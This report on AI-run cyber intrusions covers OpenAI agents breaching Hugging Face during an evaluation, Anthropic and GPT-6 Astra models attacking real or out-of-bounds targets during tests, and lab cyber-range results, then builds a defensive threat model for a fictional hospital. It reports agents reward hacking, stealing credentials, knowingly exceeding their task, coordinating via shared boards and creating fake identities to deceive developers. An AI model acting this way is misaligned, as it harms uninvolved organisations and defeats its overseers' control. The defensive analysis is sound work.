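The attacker persisted differently from the intruder in the Calder example, who needed a lasting change on the clerk's laptop. Hugging Face noticed that each of the attacker's short-lived workspaces started from nothing, yet the attacker kept rebuilding its tools and recovering its channels. The message board probably explains much of this. When one agent stopped, the others could still use the credentials, programs and notes it had shared, so the campaign could survive the loss of any single workspace.

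### Nearly 17,600 actions, mostly failures

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. The attacker tried many paths that failed, changed channels when blocked, and repeatedly returned to older leads. Hugging Face's analysts used AI to find the few steps that mattered among thousands that did not.

The daily counts that noze reports show an uneven campaign:

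| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

That averages about 160 actions an hour over four and a half days. Even on 11 July, the busiest day, the rate was roughly one every 11 seconds, close to what Unit 42 measured for a single agent in its web shell campaigns. This is surprisingly low for a campaign with hundreds of agents. One reason is that Hugging Face built its count from logs on the outside sandbox, matched against its own records, so the count is a minimum that leaves out what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems.

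The time between stages therefore matters more here than the speed of individual actions. The agents had a foothold on Saturday afternoon and access to several clusters by early Sunday morning. A company that reviews its alerts on Monday morning would have missed all of the lateral movement and the theft of both benchmark files.

The drop after 11 July came mainly from a large share of the agents stopping at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, and had little to do with Hugging Face's defences. They included all 11 that Wijk and colleagues' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why these agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process killed them. It is unknown how far the campaign would have gone at full strength. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

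### What the agents took

The stolen credentials were probably the most dangerous loss. They were for Hugging Face's VPN, several cloud environments, production databases, code repositories, internal messaging and dozens of outside services. A credential is short, but it can give an attacker access to a whole system until someone revokes it.

The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and two private files connected with CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. One file was a 16 MB archive, and the other was a 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI also reports smaller losses, such as ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models and limited results from database queries.

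According to Hugging Face, the only customer content that the agents accessed was in five datasets. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a statement in which the company says that these datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a more cautious version, which says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with those challenges. The agents also read operational records of customers' searches.

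Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents did come fairly close to the software. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which triggered an automatic build. The proposal was closed before anything reached a release. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases and no writing to them from the machines it examined. That finding is limited to those machines and the logs that survived.

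This was mostly targeted theft, in which an intruder searches for particular items and takes those. In bulk theft, an intruder copies whatever is within reach and sorts it later. The sign of exfiltration at Calder was a machine that suddenly sent several gigabytes, but both benchmark files together total less than one gigabyte. The larger file might stand out at a shipping company, but it would hardly stand out at Hugging Face, whose business is moving large files. A stolen password is too small to trigger a volume limit anywhere.

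The source code fits this description less well because it has little connection with the test. OpenAI labels one step on 13 July "large-scale exfiltration", although the items it names there are the data and code history of a single internal program. The theft of the code is partly explained by one of the leading agents' hope that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running the test, which would have made their inner workings worth studying.

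The small volume of data taken offers Hugging Face only limited reassurance, because the agents held production database credentials and had begun to map the databases. They seem to have left most of the data alone because it was no use to them, but an extortionist with the same access would have had good reason to copy it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Both companies say the agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as its designers intended. On this account, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and went to get them.

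Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. The agents did not use these flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for records of other agents' attempts, which might show how the scorer worked and so how to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so if the investigators are right, the agents could have got full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

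The two explanations overlap, since the same files could hold both solutions and clues about scoring. But the second fits the agents' behaviour better, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an answer key is little use to an agent that believes there is no legitimate answer.

The agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face. One of the employees who wrote the company's timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent had not been trying to break things and had been somewhat cautious. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent either. But agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the other agents.

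Models other than OpenAI's also cheat in this way. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. OpenAI's training had also made the problem worse. Its staff reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment, and that such probing had become more common as training went on.

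### Where the two companies' accounts differ

Hugging Face's timeline describes a single autonomous agent that drew on several OpenAI models. OpenAI describes a "collective" of agents, and Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, and the hundreds of agents shared one base and one set of credentials, so they could easily have looked like a single intruder. The number of agents matters for estimating what such an attack requires, because running one agent for four days is cheap but running 700 is expensive, at least if each has the kind of budget that OpenAI gave these.

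The timelines also differ on when the agents took full control of the outside sandbox. Dubach, working from Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered command run with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI reports that the agents first ran code on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. Both companies agree that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the discrepancy affects only the timing of the preparation.

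Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and warned that the assessment was unfinished. OpenAI's list from August is much longer. Breach reports often grow this way, and here OpenAI, the company responsible, held records that Hugging Face did not have. The list of other victims also grew. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports OpenAI's later statement that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts at four outside services. They only read data in two of the accounts, and OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to those services.

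The independent investigation settles only some of these points. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts and set the scope of their investigation, which excluded the extent of the security damage. No person could have read all the material in the six days they had, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they warn may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The researchers had strong evidence for their conclusions about motive, because they could read the attacking agents' own written reasoning, but the list of what was taken from Hugging Face relies on the two companies' accounts.

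### What it proves about deliberate attackers

Based on the incident, OpenAI predicts that hostile groups will refine such collectives and deliberately aim them at organisations, in attacks more sophisticated than this one. It considers this a credible near-term threat and advises companies to stop assuming that a skilled intrusion needs constant human direction.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is more sceptical. It appeared in the online threat diary of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, after OpenAI had admitted its part in July but before the detailed reports of August. It calls the techniques mundane and says that only the autonomy was new. It also argues that the test measured the upper limit of the model's abilities, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards, and that a story about a model too powerful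 to contain also advertises the model.

The sceptic is largely right about the techniques. Hugging Face says a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses, which included careless processing of uploaded datasets, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the incident showed agents defeating "hardened production environments". OpenAI also writes that the collective completed its objectives, but Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents find a general way to fool the scorer, and many of the agents stopped running before they could submit anything. As far as the public record shows, the stolen files did not help them pass.

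Part of the attack was more than "mundane", however, because the agents found and used flaws that the vendor of OpenAI's internal service did not know about, which few criminal groups can do routinely. The diary also cited results in which the strongest models solved only 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks, but that figure was surpassed in August. By OpenAI's count, models had between them produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, though over many attempts. The suspicion of marketing has also weakened, because the victim published its own detailed reconstruction of the attack and OpenAI admitted to having missed early signs, which could damage trust in its systems.

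In experiments by OpenAI, its agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that come with its products. OpenAI offers this as reassurance, but it has little bearing on deliberate attacks because it measures how often an agent attacks without being asked. The relevant safeguards against deliberate attacks are the filters that refuse or block such work, and they don't protect against an operator who runs an open-weight model of similar ability. The Hugging Face intrusion showed what a capable model can do without such filters, but how soon attackers will have such a model is still unknown.

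Some attackers were already using autonomous AI deliberately. Earlier in July, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, according to Fortune (2026). The autumn cases in the previous section also suggest deliberate use, but they were much smaller. None is known to have involved more than 44 agents, let alone hundreds sharing discoveries over several days.

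A deliberate attacker would also have different priorities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, judged the agents technically very capable but erratic. They repeated finished work, issued incoherent commands and often failed to conceal what they were doing, as Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports. An operator who feared arrest would want to be harder to detect, and might have to give up some of the volume of activity that let these agents find a way in. But a human operator could have directed the agents to the databases on the first evening, avoiding the days they spent on a scorer that did not exist.

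The largest gap in the evidence is the cost of the attack. OpenAI has not published the budgets it gave its agents, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave some of those figures out. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits just to analyse the transcripts. That doesn't establish what the attack cost, but it suggests that a campaign of this size was beyond the means of an ordinary criminal in July 2026. Calder Freight's contracts might bring a thief a few tens of thousands of dollars, so its risk may depend more on the price of running such agents than on their skill.

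## How to write a threat model for an AI-run intrusion

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, what they need at each stage of an attack, and where the organisation could stop them. Organisations use it mainly to decide how to spend a limited budget. If a hospital can afford either a night shift for its security team or a better-divided network, but not both, a threat model will help it decide between them more than a list of frightening incidents would.

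AI agents make this harder because estimates of what attackers can do go out of date within months. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was probably beyond the means of an ordinary criminal. In November an OpenAI model broke through a hardened simulated company network, without human help, at a median cost of $168. But nobody was defending that network, and the testers had turned off safeguards that the public cannot turn off. The writer of a threat model has to use results like these to make an assumption about what the people who might attack could do.

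Tarnside Hospitals is a fictional group of three hospitals with 6,000 employees, records on 650,000 patients, and a five-person security team that works office hours.

### Assets

Tarnside should start from harm rather than from a list of machines. For each thing it values, it should ask what would happen if an intruder read it, changed it or made it unavailable. For patient records, the main worry is an intruder reading them, since nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again. A table of drug doses is hardly secret, but a changed figure could kill someone. The laboratory system has to stay available because surgeons wait for its results.

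Other assets matter because they give access to more. The system that manages staff accounts holds no medical data, but whoever controls it can read nearly everything else. Stolen credentials were probably Hugging Face's most dangerous loss, so Tarnside lists its own credentials as assets. It also lists an AI agent that reads referral letters and books appointments, because the agent has a login to the patient records.

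Old files are worth reviewing when writing a threat model. Extortionists used to make much the same threat to every victim because tailoring it took too much work. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents could remove that limit by searching a victim's documents, images and audio for the most valuable material. Tarnside has twenty years of letters on a shared drive. No human thief would have taken the time to read them, but an agent could, so they now belong in Tarnside's threat model.

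### Adversaries

AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. So Tarnside can keep the adversaries it already worried about, such as extortionists and foreign spies interested in its clinical trials, and ask what AI now enables each of them to do.

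Zhuo and colleagues give a usable description of the extortionist. Their attacker wants money, has technical skill, and can use the best AI agents, either through a company's service or on private machines. This attacker has no state powers or inside access, and is limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. The attacker aims to maximise total profit across many varied victims, so no single victim matters much.

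An attempt is profitable on average when *p* × *v* > *c* + *h*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* the average value of a success, *c* the cost of the AI and *h* the cost of human time. Suppose a theft from a hospital brings $50,000 and the AI costs $168, the laboratory figure. With no human labour, the attacker breaks even if about one attempt in 300 succeeds. If each attempt also takes two hours of human work at $100 an hour, about one in 136 must succeed. Either rate is low enough that a hospital can't rely on being too obscure to attack.

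Human time also limits the number of attempts, since 300 attempts at two hours each would take 15 weeks of full-time work. Zhuo and colleagues argue that failures and hallucinations do not meaningfully constrain this attacker. That is persuasive for failures, which take little human time, but an invented success takes more because somebody has to check it, as the operators of GTG-1002 did.

The evidence that such criminals exist has improved quickly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers' costs had fallen largely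 because attack frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models were widely available. It added that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new.

A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, is a much stronger but still hypothetical adversary. It would be an AI system able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. Besides hacking, it would have to run its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown, and adapt as defences change. A state might build one as a weapon, and it would become an adversary in its own right if its operators lost control of it.

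One rough extrapolation puts the first HACCAs between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every seven or eight months. Progress may be faster than that. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length of task a model can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than a little under threefold. Still, success at longer test tasks is weak evidence that an agent could pay for its own servers for a month.

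Tarnside should not base next year's budget on the HACCA. Cloud and payment companies may be able to stop it by cutting off the computing power and money it needs, but a hospital cannot. Tarnside can only make itself harder to break into and detect break-ins when they happen.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, July 2026), a review, sorts the dangers by mechanism instead of by attacker. Its five classes are long chains of offensive steps, goals that conflict with the limits of the agent's environment, weaknesses in the software supply chain and in credentials, autonomous command and control (C2), and speed and scale. Speed and scale can make any of the other four worse. Siddik was studying how laboratories contain the agents they test, so the classes suit an AI developer such as OpenAI better than a hospital. They are still useful for checking a threat model organised by stage, which can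 easily leave out an agent that attacks without being told to.

Siddik also compares the evidence for each class and finds it thinnest for autonomous C2. That evidence consists mostly of proposed agent designs and the preliminary record of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it includes no independent measurement of how well defenders can detect an agent's control channel. The thousands of recorded actions show how active the attacker was, but not how much of that activity a defender would catch. Hugging Face and OpenAI have since published far more detail, but only about the same incident. Zhuo and colleagues had noticed a related gap in February, when the leading security benchmarks did not cover C2.

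### Agents that exceed their operator's intent

Most threat models assume that somebody wants the attack to happen, so an agent that goes beyond its operator's intent needs its own entry. It may choose victims and react to obstacles quite differently from a criminal's agent. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, and most got in by basic means such as exposed credentials.

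After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the review found, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

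The models were doing open-ended hacking exercises, and Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment had misunderstood each other. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that Claude came across real systems, treated them as part of the exercise, and compromised them using basic techniques. Siddik notes that in one incident the model published a malicious software package.

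The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same organisation. This rate is not the chance that an agent escapes, because the total includes every run in which internet access could have been available, and the number in which it actually was could be much smaller.

On this account the agents were misinformed, while many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were outside their task. The difference matters to whoever runs an agent, because accurate information might stop a mistaken agent but not one that knowingly goes ahead. The two can be hard to tell apart. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident and concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. AISI has also investigated why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through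 software that other people trust and install) during an AISI test. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall.

More capable models are not necessarily better at staying within their task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and created fake identities to deceive developers. Its instructions were only to complete a cyber evaluation. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and a language model simulated the whole environment, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

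An agent of this kind might target Tarnside because one of its systems resembled something in an exercise. Its behaviour would look odd for an intruder, since it would probably make no ransom demand and might ignore the patient records while searching for a file of no apparent value. The threat of prosecution would not deter an operator who doesn't know that the attack is happening. But the operators in the known cases were companies and a government institute that wanted the activity to stop and had records of it. Tarnside therefore needs a list of contacts at the major AI companies and a public address for security warnings that is monitored at weekends.

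The appointment agent is a more immediate concern because it already has a valid login inside the network and would not need to break in. Tarnside should work out what this agent could reach if it pursued a reasonable goal, such as shortening the waiting list, and ignored the limits staff had set.

### What laboratory tests found

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review published in February, found that AI systems could not carry out long attack sequences reliably. That was a fair description of the models available at the time. Much of the evidence that it is now out of date comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover from failures by itself.

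One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted 32-step attack route. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

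Small gains in reliability per step make a large difference over 32 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*³². That is about 3% at 90% per step, 27% at 96%, and 52% at 98%. A model that almost never finishes a long attack may therefore need only a few more percentage points of reliability per step to finish a quarter of them. Real agents retry failed steps, and some steps are much harder than others, so the formula is more useful for explaining the sudden change in success rates than for predicting the next one.

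AISI intended its next big test, Zero Energy, to last longer. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The median figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

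| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it could still fail in others, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. How it succeeded is at least as important as the score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Some coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, with the institute's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute spent those months building the test, whereas the model only had to pass it.

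The Zero Energy test is good evidence of what a model can do once inside a network, but it reveals little about how well a model can gain first access. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise. Internet access was off throughout, so the test also couldn't show whether a model can control a victim's machines over the internet or send data to a server there.

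Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond, so the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that somebody acts on in time. An attacker who never makes a technical mistake would then get through only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, the attacker would get through 72% of the time. These percentages are invented, and a range without defenders can't provide real ones.

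Other limits could have made the models look weaker than they are. Thesis9 quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or computing power, or with different instructions. The network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

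A threat model should not assume that an AI model can break into anything because it got a perfect score on one network. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but it did less well in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Part of the assessment used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class, which Irregular calls "Elite".

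### From a test result to an assumption

Tarnside needs to choose the test that most resembles its own network. It has old imaging machines that it cannot patch, and most of its computers can connect to most of the others. The Last Ones is therefore a closer match than Zero Energy, so Tarnside can't take comfort that only the newest models have beaten Zero Energy, the harder range.

A threat model also has to state who can use the AI model in the form that was tested. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, while OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards and vets anyone who wants broader access for security work. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. This means that the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack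 on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports the rating on the second ground. The test without safeguards is a reasonable guide to what a state with its own model might have, but it overstates what most criminals can use today.

A criminal is more likely to run an open-weight model. In July, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on the ranges was around seven months, according to The Decoder, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. If the gap is still seven months, an open model in December 2026 is about as capable as the leading closed models were in May, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra existed by September, so an open model of similar ability might appear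 around April 2027.

Both dates could be wrong by months. AISI warned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Criminals who buy illegally resold access to commercial models may be ahead of this schedule, but they still have to get past those models' safeguards.

Tarnside can now state an assumption specific enough to be proved wrong. The assumption is that, as of December 2026, a criminal can run an agent that sometimes completes a multi-stage attack on a weakly defended network without help, and can afford to try it on many hospitals. From April 2027, Tarnside will plan as if the same criminal can get through a hardened network that nobody is monitoring.

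### The hospital's threat model

The table applies this assumption to a criminal who wants to steal patient records and demand money to keep them private. The last column grades the public evidence that an AI agent can complete each stage by itself, not how likely Tarnside is to suffer it.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Where Tarnside can interrupt | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
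| First access | A flaw in a public system, a working password or a deceived employee | Patch the patient website and remote-access system first, and require a second proof of identity at login | Strong: agents have broken into real organisations, though Zero Energy adds little because of the extra access |
| Foothold | A machine that will run the attacker's program | Allow only approved programs on office and ward computers | Strong: agents achieved this at Hugging Face without human approval |
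| Remote control | A permitted outbound route | Let each type of machine contact only the destinations it needs | Thin: one well-documented incident, and Siddik found no measurements of detectability |
| Persistence | A lasting change, or a credential that survives clean-up | Make credentials expire quickly and check every new account | Thin: a few real cases, and no defenders on the ranges to remove the intruder |
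| Lateral movement | Credentials that other systems accept, and a route to them | Separate imaging machines and patient records from office computers | Strong if nobody responds: all 23 completed Zero Energy runs by the Astra models. Unknown if somebody does |
| Collection | Permission to read many records | Limit how many records one account can open | Moderate: agents selected and gathered data in several real cases |
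| Exfiltration | A route out that can carry the data | Limit how much data can go to unfamiliar destinations | Moderate: several confirmed thefts, but reports do not always show whether an agent moved the data |

A defence can be worth including even when the evidence for the threat is thin. Few people have measured how well agents maintain remote control, but the agents at Hugging Face maintained it for two days. This criminal needs an outbound route whether a person or an agent does the work, so money spent on restricting that route is useful even if the assumption about AI proves wrong.

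The table also helps Tarnside choose between a night shift and a better-divided network. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning, two days before Tarnside's security team came back to work. Dividing the network would slow an intruder down at any hour. But Zero Energy was a hardened network, and two models got through it in every completed run when nobody responded, so Tarnside can't rely on a divided network alone. It would do better to separate only the patient records and the imaging machines for now, and to spend the rest of the budget on an outside company that can watch for alerts at night and disconnect machines.

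Each of the other adversaries changes the priorities. The appointment agent needs neither first access nor a foothold, so the main defence has to be limiting what its account can read. A spy may care more about staying for a year than about copying records quickly, which makes persistence more important. An agent that has strayed from a laboratory test may never touch the patient records, in which case alerts designed around them would miss it.

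A cap on how many records one account can open looks like a good defence to add early, because it limits both the criminal and the appointment agent. A clerk at one clinic might need 60 records a day and never all 650,000. The cap doesn't protect the laboratory system, which an extortionist could shut down without reading any records, so Tarnside needs a separate table for that attack.

Tarnside should revise the threat model in April 2027, or sooner if either an open-weight model completes a hardened range or a laboratory publishes a test with active defenders. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. The results would give Tarnside better evidence for the first row of its table.

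## Limiting what an intruder can reach from a foothold

Tarnside's threat model assumes that an intruder will sometimes get in. The damage then depends heavily on what the first compromised machine or account can reach, which a defender can limit in advance. These limits matter more when an attack moves faster than people can respond. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some intruders using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Network limits set in advance can block a connection automatically, without waiting for that decision.

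### What a firewall stops

Scarfone and Hoffman's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* describes firewalls as controlling traffic between any networks or machines with different security needs. Calder Freight could therefore put one between its accounts department and its contracts database, as well as at the edge of its network.

The simplest kind of firewall is a packet filter. Data travels in small packets, each marked with its source and destination addresses and a port number that identifies the service it is meant for. The filter compares these details with a list of rules, typically from the top down, and applies the first rule that matches. According to the American standards institute NIST (2009), it does not analyse a packet's contents. Calder's list might allow anyone to reach the public website and the mail system, and end with a rule that blocks all other traffic. Tufin's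 *A comprehensive NIST firewall audit checklist* recommends this arrangement, known as "deny by default".

Most firewalls also track open connections. When the clerk in accounts opens a news site, the firewall records the connection and lets the reply in. It blocks similar packets that don't belong to a recorded connection.

Inbound firewall rules work well against strangers looking for services Calder never meant to make public. If the rules block outside connections to the contracts database, an agent on the internet can't try passwords on it or exploit a flaw in it directly.

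Inbound rules do little against an intruder with valid credentials. Suppose an agent logs in to Calder's VPN with the clerk's password. The connection matches the rule for staff working from home, and the addresses and port numbers don't show that the clerk isn't the one logging in. Once the agent is inside, its traffic to the file server doesn't cross the firewall at the edge of the network.

The FBI says ARTEX users have got in through leaked credentials, stolen VPN settings and trusted links from partner companies, among other routes. One compromise, which affected customers of a cloud backup service, gave access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. The FBI's list of entry routes contains more software flaws than stolen logins, so Todd's summary in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, "logging in, not breaking in", is only partly right. Inbound rules were also weak long before AI agents. NIST revised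 its firewall guidance in 2009 because threats were moving from the edge of networks to the interior, according to Route Fifty's *Changes in threat landscape require new approach for firewalls* (2009).

### The order of work

*ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published by Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 October, presents AI-run intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks as a new paradigm of machine-speed attacks and offers guidance on remediation. A month later, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommended this guidance to defenders but stressed that the techniques and flaws were familiar, as in the earlier cases. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at American government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, where the frameworks added speed, more targets and a wider variety of paths. The two descriptions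 are compatible because a familiar technique is harder to stop when the defender has three hours instead of three weeks.

CISA's list starts with reducing what the internet can reach and with patching, then moves on to authentication, least privilege and segmentation. That order makes sense for a company like Calder, which can install an urgent patch this week but may need months to divide its network. Short-lived credentials are best introduced after least privilege, because renewing a permission every hour has little value if nobody needs it.

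### Fast patching

Patching mainly blocks first access by closing flaws in systems that strangers can reach. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, reports Verizon's finding that about 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in its report's 19 years. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) ranks exploited flaws first for the sixth year running. The two companies now agree on the order, though they evidently count different sets of cases.

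Heaton also reports that the median time to patch has risen from 32 to 43 days, and that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers is under two days. If an exploit appears on day 2, a company that patches on day 43 is exposed for 41 days, compared with one day for a company that patches on day 3.

No company can patch everything in three days, so it has to choose what to patch first. CISA's June directive replaced severity scores with an assessment of real-world risk (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The assessment is based on whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Depending on the result, agencies have 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or until the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*).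 Weekends count towards the three days, but an agency can also meet that deadline by switching the system off or disconnecting it from the internet.

The main drawback of patching is disruption. Tarnside can't restart its laboratory system while surgeons are waiting for results, and a faulty update might stop the system for longer than an intruder would. Patching often misses forgotten machines, though a network scan can find devices that aren't in the inventory. Patching also can't stop an attack through a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, or remove an intruder who got in before the patch.

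Internal machines need patches too. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's test environment used a publicly known flaw to take control of the machine they were running on, then moved through the systems connected to it.

### Strong authentication

CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware security key, that works only with the genuine site. A fake login page can collect the clerk's password but nothing usable from the key. This interrupts first access with a stolen password, and also lateral movement if internal systems require the same proof. If a key costs $30 and each of Calder's 300 employees gets two, the company pays $18,000. The help desk also has to deal with lost keys.

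An old login route that accepts only a password can let an intruder bypass the keys, so CISA also tells organisations to eliminate such routes. Calder can find them by searching its logs for successful logins without a second factor. The login software may also have flaws. According to Mandiant, Google disclosed in May that a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool.

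Session hijacking is a harder problem because people prove their identity only at the start of a session. In another case that Mandiant investigated, an intruder took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, collected access tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. A stronger login would not have helped if the developer had already logged in. One possible sign of a hijacked session is that it continues from a machine where nobody logged in.

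### Least privilege

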